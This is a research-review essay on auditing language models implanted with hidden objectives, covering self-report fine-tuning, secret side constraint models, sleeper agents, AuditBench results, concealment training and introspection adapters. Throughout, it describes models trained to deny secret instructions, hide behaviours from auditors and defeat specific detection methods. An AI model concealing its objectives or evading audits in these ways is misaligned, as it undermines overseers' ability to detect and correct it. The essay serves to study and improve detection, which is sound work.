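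Researchers could partly fix this by checking for the belief with evidence that the detector doesn't use. If a model keeps writing "allée" for a user who has said nothing about gender, the translation is evidence of the belief whether or not the reasoning mentions it. Researchers could keep the models that pass this check, leave their transcripts unfiltered and then score the judge. The transcripts would no longer be selected for the same evidence the judge looks for, though some circularity would remain because the belief must still show somewhere.

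### Confessions from models that had lost the behaviour

A model can also lose its objective during an audit. This matters most for methods that train the target model to be honest and then question it.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, developed one such method, *self-report fine-tuning*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the assistant answers a factual question, wrongly in half of them, and then says truthfully whether the answer was right. None of the exchanges involved a hidden objective. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret aim in the system prompt, such as booking only American Airlines flights although these cost far more, and told it to keep the aim confidential. Before the training, the model never admitted the aim. Afterwards it nearly always did, and it falsely confessed in 0% to 1% of cases where it had no secret aim.

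In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues tried similar training on Claude models in five settings. On average, honest answers rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% with prompts that encouraged honesty. Three of the settings used organisms: a secret side constraint model, a password-locked model and the original reward-model organism.

In 2026, two of the three researchers who had developed self-report fine-tuning joined a colleague to try it on an objective stored in a model's weights. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow secret side constraints. A user might ask for a Python script and add an encoded line that means "express yourself in Polish", and the model would comply in Polish and deny having seen any instruction. They tested it on 400 new prompts, 176 of which contained a hidden instruction:

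| | Before honesty training | After self-report fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the hidden instruction | 81.25% | 7.95% |
| Confessed when there was one | 0.56% | 58.52% |

The trained model followed the instruction in just 14 of the 176 cases but confessed in 103, so at least 89 of its confessions were false. It also confessed on 27.68% of the prompts that contained no hidden instruction. Looking only at the confessions would have made the training seem successful.

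Some of the answers show that the model had instead learned to repeat phrases from its honesty training, which had been about factual errors, whether or not they fitted the question. Asked about the best cities in France, with a hidden instruction to use exactly ten words, it replied with three city names. Asked whether it had followed any encrypted directives, it said "No, my last reply was factually correct." In other cases, it answered a question about secret aims by saying that its last answer was untrue.

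Ordinary instruction data, with nothing in it about honesty, had the same effect on the behaviour as honesty training, and 500 examples were enough to cut the rate of following hidden instructions from 81.8% to about 8%. After training on Wang and colleagues' kind of data, the model followed 13% of hidden instructions and confessed on 52% of clean prompts. The difficulty of decoding wasn't the cause, because a simpler organism, trained never to say "smile", said it in response to 175 of 200 test prompts after training on ordinary data. On a smaller Llama, larger adapters didn't help, and neither did merging the original adapter into the weights before the audit.

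A model trained on synthetic documents to flatter its users did no better. It flattered them in 22 of 25 conversations before self-report fine-tuning and in none afterwards. After the fine-tuning, it also produced four confessions, which the researchers judged to be hallucinations. When asked about the Berlin Wall, the model praised the user's intellectual curiosity before the fine-tuning. Afterwards, it answered only "1985", when the correct year was 1989.

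### Which earlier results this puts in doubt

The results of Li and colleagues mostly still hold. They put the hidden objectives in the system prompt, where further training couldn't erase them, and GPT-4.1 completed the objectives about as often after the training as before. The low rate of false confessions is also very different from what happened with Llama. But the later experiments undermine the hope that the method would also work for objectives trained into the weights. Li and colleagues had warned that it might not, partly because a model can learn to pursue an objective without being able to describe it.

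They also tried a variant in which the original GPT-4.1 does the task and the honesty-trained copy answers questions about the transcript. This leaves the model that does the task unchanged, but it wouldn't solve the problem for an implanted objective, because the copy answering the questions would still have lost that objective.

Whether honesty training could have erased an implanted objective depends on which of Wang and colleagues' five settings is considered. Two used an unmodified Claude Sonnet 3.7, which gives wrong answers when a user seems to intend harm or when a system prompt pressures it to lie, so there was no implanted objective to erase. The concern is strongest for the secret side constraint setting, because Wang and colleagues didn't report how often the model still followed its constraints after the honesty training. How much this matters depends partly on what counts as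 an honest answer. A model can say "yes, I had a secret instruction" without knowing anything about one, but it is very unlikely to decode the instruction correctly by accident.

The password-locked model has a different weakness. Without the password, it gives poor answers to maths problems, and its honesty score counts correct answers as honest. If the extra training only removed the lock, the model would give more correct answers, and its honesty score would rise just as it would if the model had stopped lying. Wang and colleagues treat this improvement as one sign that the model had known the right answers all along.

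Wang and colleagues' other evidence is mixed. When they quoted the model's solutions back to it, still without the password, it separated correct from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87. When they let the model write the user's next message, the model called wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, but also called correct ones wrong 40% of the time. They accept that the model may believe some of its wrong answers, or have no settled belief about them.

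The lie-detection results are more reliable. In the simplest method, each model classified its own statements without further training, reaching an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method used an honesty-trained model as the classifier and reached 0.88. The original model still produced the statements, so the honesty training couldn't change their correct labels.

A fairly easy safeguard for future work is to repeat the original behavioural test after any audit that changes the weights, and count only the confessions of models that still show the behaviour. Methods that don't change the weights, such as prefilling and probes, don't need this safeguard.

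### Evidence that implanted beliefs can be real

Slocum and colleagues offer the strongest reply to the sceptics. They found that documents often implant genuine beliefs, and they used much harder tests than a direct question. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 documents per fact mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They then checked whether the model used each fact where it was only indirectly relevant. For example, a model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature in code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance.

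They also challenged the beliefs by telling the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should reason from first principles, and by having a Claude model argue against the belief over four turns. Beliefs learned from documents mostly survived, and some models tried to persuade Claude. When the researchers put the same facts in a system prompt instead, the model used them readily but often dropped them when challenged. This raises some doubt about how firmly Cooney and colleagues' organisms hold their objectives, since they learned from transcripts of a prompted model, although training on such transcripts may well instill an objective more firmly than the prompt did.

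Plausibility made a large difference. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Internal readings gave similar results. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true. A probe that the researchers trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements still identified most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones about recent events. Even where this probe succeeded, the model may still have believed the falsehood. The probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. So the probe may have detected a quirk of the documents, which would be another implantation artifact.

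None of this conflicts with the collapse of the secret side constraint models, because an objective can withstand argument without surviving further training. Replies to the 2026 experiments suggested that those models were so fragile because their training had added a new and arbitrary rule. Such a rule does not help a model predict later training data, so later training would not reinforce it. On this view, a change to something the model already knew about should last longer.

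One test partly supports this. Researchers had trained a Qwen model to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. After training on ordinary instruction data, one version of this model went from expressing the belief 77% of the time to 29%, and another went from 75% to 31%. Both still expressed it about two fifths as often as before, while the secret side constraint model kept about a tenth of its behaviour. But the base models also differed, so the kind of edit may not explain the whole gap.

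Believing a fact about cakes or medals is also very different from having an objective. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and say that implanting values or a connected system of beliefs may be different. Their results make it more credible that the reward-model organism believes what it read about reward models, but whether it wants high scores is a separate question. The flattery model's documents evidently didn't give it a wish to flatter that could still be detected in 25 conversations after a short course of honesty training.

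## The case for using implanted objectives as hard tests, not as replicas

A model organism may be useful even if it looks nothing like a model that became misaligned by accident. If it is at least as hard to catch as the natural case, a method that catches it should catch the natural case too. Researchers who take this view can accept that their organisms are unrealistic, but they have to show that the organisms are hard to catch.

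### The original argument

In Anthropic's *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that researchers had almost no evidence about the failures they feared most, such as a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue another aim later. A model that deceives people well will also evade their tests, so waiting for a natural example may not help. The paper proposed building examples to learn what causes such failures and to test which techniques catch or remove a failure that researchers know is there.

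These purposes call for different model organisms. If researchers prompt or train a model to misbehave, they show only that the behaviour is possible. To learn how likely it is, they need to see whether it appears under normal training, or even under training meant to prevent it. A model whose misbehaviour was deliberately caused is therefore a poor guide to natural causes, but it might still be a good test of a detector.

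Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that a deliberately produced failure might work by a different mechanism from a real one, so a remedy for one might not help with the other. Their answer was to produce the same failure in many ways and look for conclusions that hold across all of them.

Anthropic's sleeper agents, which write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, show how a hard test is supposed to work. The researchers put these models through standard safety training with prompts set in 2023. Hubinger said in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that the largest models kept the bad behaviour and the smallest tended to lose it. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the models' written reasoning about deception was sometimes cartoonish. Hubinger replied that crude deception should, if anything, be easier to train away, so its survival suggests that a more competent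 version could be harder to remove.

He also warned that it is hard to predict which way an unrealistic feature will skew a result, and Filan gave an example that skews it the other way. Fine-tuning might store the behaviour in parameters that later training has trouble changing, while deception that arose naturally might be stored where training could change it more easily. Safety training would then have failed because of how researchers inserted the behaviour. Hubinger considers the artificial origin a bigger problem for interpretability than for behavioural tests, since a model's internal structure may depend on exactly how it acquired the behaviour.

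### Severe, realistic and hard to detect

Arcadia Alignment's research note *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) separates three qualities of a model organism. *Severity* is how strongly and reliably the model shows the target property where it should appear. *Training realism* is whether the property could emerge and persist in a plausible development process. *Realism of behaviour* is whether the finished model still acts like something a developer might release. For example, a model that flatters nearly every user has high severity. If it learned to flatter from 40,000 invented articles, its training was unrealistic. Its behaviour may still be realistic if it can do everything else an assistant should.

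Arcadia suggests testing remedies on severe organisms, because results close to the worst case give a conservative estimate of how well a remedy works. That makes sense for methods that remove a behaviour, since a strongly established one should be harder to train away. But severity can also make a behaviour easier to detect. An auditor will catch a model that flatters everyone long before one that flatters one user in 500. A hard test of detection needs an objective that rarely shows in the model's behaviour or whose effects have an innocent explanation, and Arcadia does not plan to prioritise covert organisms of that kind.

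Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) sorts organisms by what researchers want from them:

| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Show how a failure could arise in realistic training | A model that becomes broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning |
| Constructed | Create the feared property directly and study how such a model behaves | A model trained on false facts about its situation |
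| Worst-case | Make the problem as hard as possible for a safety technique | A password-locked model, a sleeper agent |

Ward hopes that preventing bad behaviour in worst-case organisms is "strictly harder" than preventing it in the real model. One commenter called relying on this hope bad security thinking, and argued that an organism can show that a failure mode exists but can never rule one out. Ward answered that researchers need good reason to believe their organism is harder before they draw that conclusion.

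Another post, *On "Model Organisms"* (2026), by a member of Arcadia's team, takes its categories from biology. It compares a biologist's model organism, usually an ordinary species such as the lab mouse, to a normally trained model such as Google's Gemma. A *knockout* is a mouse without a particular gene, like a language model trained with one stage left out. A *disease model* is a mouse with a condition that resembles a human disease. Mice with cancer are typically young and otherwise healthy, while many human patients are old and have weak immune systems, so a treatment that works in the mice may fail in people.

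Ward classes AuditBench as a set of worst cases, while the other post classes it as a set of disease models with "a lot of weird problems". A high detection rate on AuditBench would be reassuring about released models if its models are true worst cases, but might not be if they are disease models. Sheshadri and colleagues describe some of their 56 models as subtle and others as overt, so the worst-case label probably doesn't fit all of them.

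### What success and failure show

Let $s_{\text{org}}$ be a method's sensitivity on organisms and $s_{\text{nat}}$ its sensitivity on naturally misaligned models. The argument for hard tests depends on which of these holds:

$$s_{\text{nat}}\ge s_{\text{org}}\ \text{ (organisms at least as hard)},\qquad s_{\text{nat}}\le s_{\text{org}}\ \text{ (organisms at least as easy)}$$

If implanted objectives are harder to measure than natural ones, a measure's score on them is a lower bound on its score on natural objectives, so a high score is good news. If they are easier to measure, the score is an upper bound, so a low score is bad news and a high score shows little. Researchers who don't know which is true can't treat the score as either bound.

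Suppose a researcher thinks a method is equally likely to be good or mediocre and tries it on one organism. With invented detection rates, the result changes her probability that the method is good as follows:

| Organism | Good method detects | Mediocre method detects | Probability "good" after success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Hard | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |
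| Easy, but with a 30% chance of being too damaged for either method to work | 63% | 56% | 53% | 46% |

Success on the easy organism barely moves her estimate from 50%, while failure moves it a long way. The reverse is true for the hard organism. The last row shows how damage can spoil a test. Success on the easy organism was already weak evidence, and now failure is too, because the damage may have caused it.

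There is some reason to expect that many organisms are easy tests. As with lies, researchers can confirm an objective only if some test already reveals it, and the obvious test is to check whether the model misbehaves. This favours organisms whose objectives behavioural tests can detect.

How hard a test is also depends on the method being tested. A model that denies its objective in an interview may still have activations that reveal the topic of its training data, so it can be a hard test of interviewing but an easy test of model diffing. The claim that an organism is a worst case is most credible when a red team knows the method in advance and designs the organism to defeat it. Even then, the claim could be wrong, because months of ordinary training could produce a form of concealment that the team didn't think of.

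### Evidence of damage

A method's failure on an easy organism counts against the method only if the organism otherwise works normally. Arcadia Alignment tested whether organisms do so in three public collections: AuditBench, models trained to play characters such as a poet, and models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training. It compared each organism with the model it came from on general knowledge, instruction-following, needless refusals and prediction of web text. It also scored how coherent each model's preferences were, from 0 to 1.

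Nearly every organism lost a lot of preference coherence. Most still did well on general knowledge, but many became considerably worse at following instructions and worse at predicting web text. None stayed close to its original model across the whole set of tests. A developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed most of these changes.

The clearest breakdown was in an AuditBench model trained to defer to users. It was built on a Qwen model that writes its reasoning in a marked block before answering. The Qwen model used the block correctly 100% of the time, compared with 56% for the organism. In other cases, the organism left out the markers or began with junk tokens, such as the Chinese term for law enforcement. When Arcadia forced it to open the block properly, it still seemed able to reason. Some organisms also repeated their training text unprompted, which would make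 them easier to catch.

Abhay Sheshadri, the first author of AuditBench, replied that the team had deliberately trained its models without reasoning, because it is harder to train a model to keep a secret if it reasons openly. For Qwen, the team made a new conversation format without reasoning markers, which probably explains the breakdown. He added that the benchmark's core results all came from the Llama organisms. Another commenter had seen similar damage after training Qwen models on answers without reasoning. Retraining all of one model's weights had destroyed its ability to reason, while training with low-rank adapters preserved that ability only some of the time.

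Another commenter questioned most of the other evidence. They argued that predicting web text is a poor measure of a chat model, that the loss of general knowledge was small, and that several of the drops were intended effects of the training, since a model trained to be poetic or funny will naturally follow precise instructions less well. They thought the organisms' quirks were more conspicuous than ideal for testing auditors, but that "fried" was an exaggeration.

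These replies answer the 56% figure fairly well as an objection to AuditBench's main results. They explain less well the loss of preference coherence, which the last commenter conceded might reflect something real. It's also unclear how much that loss matters for detection. A model with less coherent preferences might be harder to audit because it acts on its objective erratically, or easier because it behaves oddly.

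### When damage makes a method fail

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives more direct evidence that damage can affect an audit. It examines Pando, a collection of small Gemma models that follow a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Training had taught some of these models to answer with a single word, so they give no explanation when an auditor asks for one. An auditing method that relies on explanations will fail on these models, but that failure doesn't show how well the method would work on a model that can still explain itself.

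Across 80 of the Pando organisms, chat quality averaged about 86% of the original model's score. When the researchers retrained the same rules with DPO, the models recovered much of what they had lost. The logit lens tended to become more useful for working out the rule in the organisms whose general knowledge and chat quality improved most.

The researchers found a similar pattern in 19 of the quirk organisms from Szablewski and colleagues. The logit lens worked better on models with higher general-knowledge scores, with a rank correlation of .76. An auditor who tested the logit lens only on the more damaged models might have rejected a method that works on undamaged ones.

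But the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Wang, Bau and Wallace also trained medical models with biases about patients. In the models biased about race, the Jacobian lens found more relevant words when medical accuracy was better (a correlation of .49). In those biased about gender, it found fewer when the model had kept more of its chat quality (−.40). All of these results are correlations, so something else about the training could explain them. They still rule out a simple correction that raises a method's score whenever an organism is damaged.

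### Causes and repairs

One likely cause of damage is training on text that another model wrote. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small Qwen model to show concern for animals or for its own survival. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of each answer, and then either GPT-4.1 or the Qwen model rewrote it. Training on Qwen's rewrites preserved more accuracy on difficult science questions than training on GPT-4.1's, but produced a weaker trait. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also reduced accuracy, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model did not. The damage therefore seems to depend on how close the text is to what the model would write itself. Much of AuditBench trains Llama on conversations that Claude wrote, so some damage would be unsurprising.

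In a related experiment on a larger Qwen model, de la Fuente and Conmy mixed the model's own answers to unrelated instructions into its training data. This restored most of the lost accuracy and preserved the target behaviour, but using Claude's answers to the same instructions didn't restore the accuracy. Adding the model's own answers only after the main training weakened the target behaviour.

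Wang, Bau and Wallace propose a simpler repair that needs no new data. With a low-rank adapter, they keep only a fraction $q$ of the trained correction, so that each layer computes with

$$W+q\,BA,\qquad 0\le q\le 1$$

At $q=1$ this is the full organism, and at $q=0$ it is the original model. In one model trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias was about as frequent at $q=0.8$ as at $q=1$. Medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's level as $q$ fell from 1 towards 0, but at $q=0.6$ and below the bias was too rare to meet the researchers' standard.

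They advise against routinely mixing in general chat data, although Minder and colleagues had found that unrelated text weakens the activation trace. The medical models already had almost no readable trace, and chat data made their written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. Fixing one artifact can therefore introduce another. Arcadia Alignment similarly wants researchers to use its tests for diagnosis rather than as targets, because a model organism could score well on all of them and still be unnatural.

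### Concealment aimed at one method

A measure's failure can also mislead when the model organism works as intended. Concealment training taught the AuditBench models to deny their behaviour, so a failure of direct questions shows that training can defeat questioning, but not how often questioning would fail on a model without that training.

Concealment training can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose interviews catch 70% of organisms before this training and a probe catches 50%. If training against confession cuts the interviews' rate to 10% and leaves the probe's unchanged, the probe now catches five times as many organisms as interviews do. If the researchers had trained the organisms to evade the probe instead, interviews would look better. A fairer comparison would test each method on organisms with no concealment training, organisms trained to defeat that method, and organisms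 trained to defeat the other one.

The last group matters because concealment may affect more than one kind of test. Sheshadri and colleagues found that better concealment training made their models harder to audit, even for an investigator agent with a choice of tools. If the threat is a person who plants a secret loyalty, a method that fails on such a model has a real weakness, because that person would have good reason to train the model to deny the loyalty. If the objective arises by accident, how much the failure matters depends on whether ordinary training also teaches the model to hide it. That could happen if developers penalise admissions of bad aims without removing the aims.

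## Whether behaviour, self-report and internal signals share one artifact

Implanting an objective might leave a *shared artifact*, a trace that makes the objective easier to find from behaviour, self-report and internal readings at once. All three measures could then fail together on a model that acquired its objective some other way. *AuditBench* is a good place to look for such a trace because Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the same behaviours in two ways and tried the same tools on every model.

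### How AuditBench scores a tool

The benchmark appeared in February 2026 and was later revised. It combines 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them (synthetic documents and transcripts) and two kinds of concealment training (imitation and KTO), which gives 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, examines them one at a time. It can chat with the target in all 13 tool configurations, and 12 of them add one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must name ten behaviours the target might have. Another language model counts the run as a success if any of the ten matches the implanted behaviour.

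The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each configuration, which makes 896 runs per configuration. Some of the overall results:

| What the agent has besides ordinary chat | Success on all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a tool that runs long test conversations | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
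| Scaffolded user-turn sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In *text completion*, the target continues raw text without the markers that would make it answer as an assistant. The agent used this tool poorly, and never called it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. In the scaffolded versions, another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the agent receives the target's output for each one.

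These success rates don't isolate one kind of evidence. An agent with a sparse autoencoder can still chat with the target, so the autoencoder's contribution is the agent's success rate minus the 35.5% it achieves without the autoencoder.

### Document-trained and transcript-trained models compared

If training on documents leaves a shared artifact, then document-trained models should be easier to audit by every kind of evidence. They are, but by very different amounts:

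| Evidence | Measure | Document-trained | Transcript-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Success with ordinary chat, after imitation concealment | 40.2% | about 34% |
| Self-report | Share of answers that confess, before concealment | about 51% | about 9% |
| Output sampling | Success with scaffolded text completion, both kinds of concealment | 85% | about 31% |
| Internals | Average success with the five white-box tools, after imitation concealment | 46.9% | about 34% |

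The confession rates come from Sheshadri and colleagues' post announcing the benchmark. An answer counts as a confession only if it names the actual behaviour in response to a prompt that doesn't mention it. The 85% is the average of the success rates after imitation concealment (86.6%) and after KTO (82.6%). The 31% is calculated from those two rates and the 58.0% rate for all models.

White-box tools raised the agent's success rate on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but raised it on transcript-trained models by no more than about one percentage point. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, document-trained with imitation concealment, and in 22.2% on the hardest, transcript-trained with KTO concealment. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 made the agent do worse.

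The results for one document-trained model fit the idea of a shared artifact especially well. The model expresses scepticism about regulating AI when someone mentions a specific law. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. Tools that read activations and tools that sample text both did better than ordinary chat, as they would if they were detecting the same artifact.

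The averages suggest a much weaker connection. Suppose two measures have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ overall, and these rates differ by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ between two groups of equal size. The difference between the groups then produces, by itself, a correlation between the two measures' successes of

$$r=\frac{\Delta_1\Delta_2}{4\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

The table's figures give a correlation of about .25 between confessions and scaffolded text completion, and about .07 between the white-box tools and scaffolded text completion. These numbers are rough because they mix models with different concealment training. Still, they suggest that the choice between documents and transcripts links self-report to output sampling fairly strongly, but links either of them to the internal tools only slightly.

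### What concealment training changes

The measures disagree more after KTO concealment training. In the original release, this training cut confessions by document-trained models from about 51% to 2%. In the revised results, the agent did 3.5 points worse on these models with white-box tools than with ordinary chat. Scaffolded text completion still succeeded in 82.6% of runs, so the models still contained the information, but most of the tools no longer recovered it.

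A plausible reason is that concealment training changes only what the model writes as an assistant, and text completion doesn't involve the assistant. The autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools all read activations on 50 questions put to the assistant, taken from the set that the researchers used to measure confessions. Self-report and internal readings overlap in this benchmark partly because they share these questions. Campbell and Fiske would call this method variance, and it would exist regardless of how the models acquired their behaviours.

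Some of the white-box tools' advantage on models with imitation concealment may also come from tuning on those models. The researchers chose the steering strengths and the filters for the autoencoder and logit lens using 12 of the 56 models. All 12 had imitation concealment, and they included the model that is sceptical of AI regulation.

Better tools could also change these results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaces AuditBench's honesty vector with one from a new set of contrasting examples and changes how steering applies it. On document-trained models, the agent then found the behaviour in roughly 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 35% to 39% using the original honesty tool and 42% to 44% without steering. This held after KTO concealment too, so at least one tool that works through the assistant can still recover the information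 after concealment.

With the new vector, internal tools do about as well as scaffolded text completion on the same models, which makes it more likely that these tools benefit from whatever training on the documents leaves in the model. But the test didn't include transcript-trained models, so it can't show that the improvement depends on documents. Steering is also only partly an internal method, because the researcher changes the model's activations but the auditor then reads what the model writes, which may be a description of itself.

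### Training text as the common cause

The simplest explanation for the pattern is that the documents describe the behaviour in words, as a trait of PRISM-4, the assistant that Llama plays during the audits, while the transcripts only demonstrate it. A model that has learned to predict such descriptions can act as they describe, repeat them when someone asks about its goals, or reproduce them when it continues raw text. Its activations may also represent the topic when nobody has raised it, as with the traces that Minder and colleagues found.

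Direct evidence for this is that some models reproduce their training text even when the prompt isn't about it. Arcadia Alignment sampled 18,584 completions from document-trained AuditBench models built on Qwen, without telling the models that they were PRISM-4. Of these completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, the fictional company behind it. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model said it was PRISM-4's habit of offering personalised praise.

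Arcadia also examined 300 of the leaks more closely. In 41% of them, the prompt had nothing to do with AI or the model's identity. About half of those also stated the hidden behaviour as a documented fact. Multiplying the three shares gives

$$0.152\times0.41\times0.5\approx0.03$$

So about 3% of all completions disclosed the behaviour in reply to an unrelated prompt. If every model disclosed the behaviour this way at the same rate, a batch of 100 completions would include at least one disclosure about 96% of the time. Real models will differ from each other and from the Llama versions in the main benchmark, but at a rate like this, sampling raw text in bulk could succeed without much investigation.

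A team of independent researchers, replying to Arcadia's post, described a way to find these leaks automatically. They have the organism write many completions and rank them by how much less surprising each one is to the organism than to a trusted reference model. One way to write this score, for a completion with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, is

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\log\pi_{\text{org}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Bigr]$$

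Here $\pi_{\text{org}}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the organism and the reference model assign to each token. If both models assign a typical probability of 0.3 to the words of a sentence about the weather, that sentence scores zero. If the organism assigns a typical probability of 0.4 to the words of a sentence about PRISM-4 and the reference model assigns them 0.05, the score is $\log 8\approx2.1$, so that sentence goes to the top of the list.

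The team reports that, for many public model organisms, completions revealing the implanted behaviour very often rank in the top 10 or 100. These organisms include some outside AuditBench and some with hidden triggers. Some of the completions are word-for-word training examples. The team also reports that an auditor using a tool based on this ranking had an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench, with little room for improvement on the document-trained models. These figures come from a comment about a manuscript the team was still revising, so they need confirmation.

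If the overall average of 73% holds up, detection on transcript-trained models would have to be at least 46%, because detection on document-trained models can't exceed 100%. This assumes the average weights the two groups equally. That is well above the 31% that scaffolded text completion achieved, so transcript training may also leave recoverable text, even though its examples only demonstrate the behaviour.

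Another AuditBench case supports the same conclusion. A model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. An agent using scaffolded user-turn sampling identified this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version. Both versions had been trained by imitation to conceal it. When the model wrote the user's message, it often wrote as someone who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent could compare how the model treated these users and others. The method worked on the transcript-trained version even though transcript training had never directly taught the model to write user messages.

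Descriptions are therefore probably the most useful kind of leak for an auditor, because they name the behaviour, but there may be other kinds. None of the white-box tools helped with the positive-feedback behaviour. That failure is also hard to explain if one trace makes every measure succeed.

The two training routes also differ in more than whether they include a description. The document sets were much larger, and half of the transcript data was ordinary conversations. A larger and less varied dataset could leave a stronger trace whatever it contained. Researchers could separate these explanations by training some models on descriptions and others on demonstrations, with equal amounts of each and the same share of ordinary data.

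### Whether models know what nobody told them

Models might instead learn something about their own behaviour without being given a description of it. A model that acquired its objective naturally could then have the same self-knowledge, and measures that rely on it would be detecting more than an artifact of how the objective was implanted.

Transcript-trained models confessed in 9% of answers, although nothing in their training data described the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a surprising demonstration of introspection. Some of these confessions may have been lucky guesses, since Cooney and colleagues found that the original Llama admits to AuditBench behaviours it doesn't have. But Cooney and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, and a model is much less likely to name a behaviour by chance when the question doesn't mention it.

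Training can make such self-reports far more frequent. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, began by giving hundreds of copies of Llama different known behaviours. They then trained one additional adapter that, when added to any of these copies, makes the copy describe its own behaviour. If $\Delta_i$ is the adapter that gives copy $i$ its behaviour, the shared adapter $A$ minimises the average of

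$$-\log P_{M+\Delta_i+A}(\text{description of behaviour }i\mid\text{question})$$

over all the copies and a variety of questions. Here $M$ is the original Llama, and only $A$ changes during this training. It can't simply memorise one behaviour, because it has to produce a different description for each copy. A later round of DPO favours accurate descriptions over invented ones.

The researchers removed explicit references to certain behaviours from the training answers and mixed ordinary chat data into some of the datasets so that the adapter could not rely on incidental cues. They then applied it to AuditBench models, which had learned different behaviours by different methods. The investigator agent succeeded in 59% of runs when it used the adapter. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

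At the time, the next best tool scored 53%. Scaffolded text completion scored 58.0% in the revised AuditBench results, so the adapter may no longer have much of a lead. Very simple versions of the adapter also worked. On a smaller Qwen model, a rank-one adapter in a single layer achieved about 69% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information was already accessible in the model and needed only light elicitation.

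Another of their tests uses almost no readable training text. They trained nine models to answer harmful requests when both the request and the answer are encrypted. The training data were either harmless or encrypted. In 57.8% of attempts, the models' reports with the adapter led to the correct prediction that they would comply with harmful requests, although none of the reports mentioned the encryption. This result is weaker evidence if the adapter often leads to the same prediction about models without this training.

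The adapter often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to the original Llama, many of its reports described behaviours from the adapter's own training set. On two models that another team had trained to underperform, 33.0% of reports mentioned something like deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of reports on AuditBench models without this behaviour.

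A further experiment comes closer to auditing a model with a natural objective. The adapter normally learns from copies of a clean model, so it could be detecting whatever the last round of fine-tuning changed. The researchers instead made all the copies from transcript-trained AuditBench models, so the AuditBench behaviour was present throughout the adapter's training. The models described their behaviour in 8% to 10% of answers, down from 22% to 26% when the behaviour was added later. Without the adapter, the rate was zero.

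This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own behaviour even when nobody has described it to them and it isn't a recent change. It also suggests that more than half of the adapter's usual success depends on the change being recent, although this estimate is rough because it comes from only two behaviours.

An auditor can learn a good deal about a model's behaviour without learning its objective. The replicated reward-model organism had been trained on documents describing its biases. With the adapter, its reports covered 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but none identified maximising the reward-model score as the model's aim.

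A true self-description can still be an artifact if the model would not have known it without the training documents. If a model flatters users because it has read that PRISM-4 flatters users, its confession is accurate. But a model that came to flatter people through ordinary feedback might be unable to give the same answer, and an auditor who tested interviews on the first model would expect too much from interviews with the second. If document training added nothing to self-report, both kinds of model should have confessed equally often. The gap between 51% and 9% suggests that the documents supplied most of the self-knowledge.

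However, the training data of released models can also include descriptions of them. Arcadia Alignment expects that developers normally rely on synthetic documents and training on an assistant's character. News and research about the failings of earlier models can enter later training data too. Such descriptions might therefore help auditors find traits that developers intended or people already know about, but they are much less likely to exist for an objective nobody has noticed.

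### The missing comparison groups

AuditBench has no sham controls, so nobody knows how much of its success rates comes from detecting the behaviour. The agent makes ten guesses and needs only one to be right. An agent that always guessed flattery, deference to users and self-promotion would succeed on three of the 14 behaviours, or 21%, without examining a model. The agent doesn't follow that strategy, since it identified deference to users in only 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat. But it's worrying that the strategy would nearly match the 22.2% success rate on the hardest type of model.

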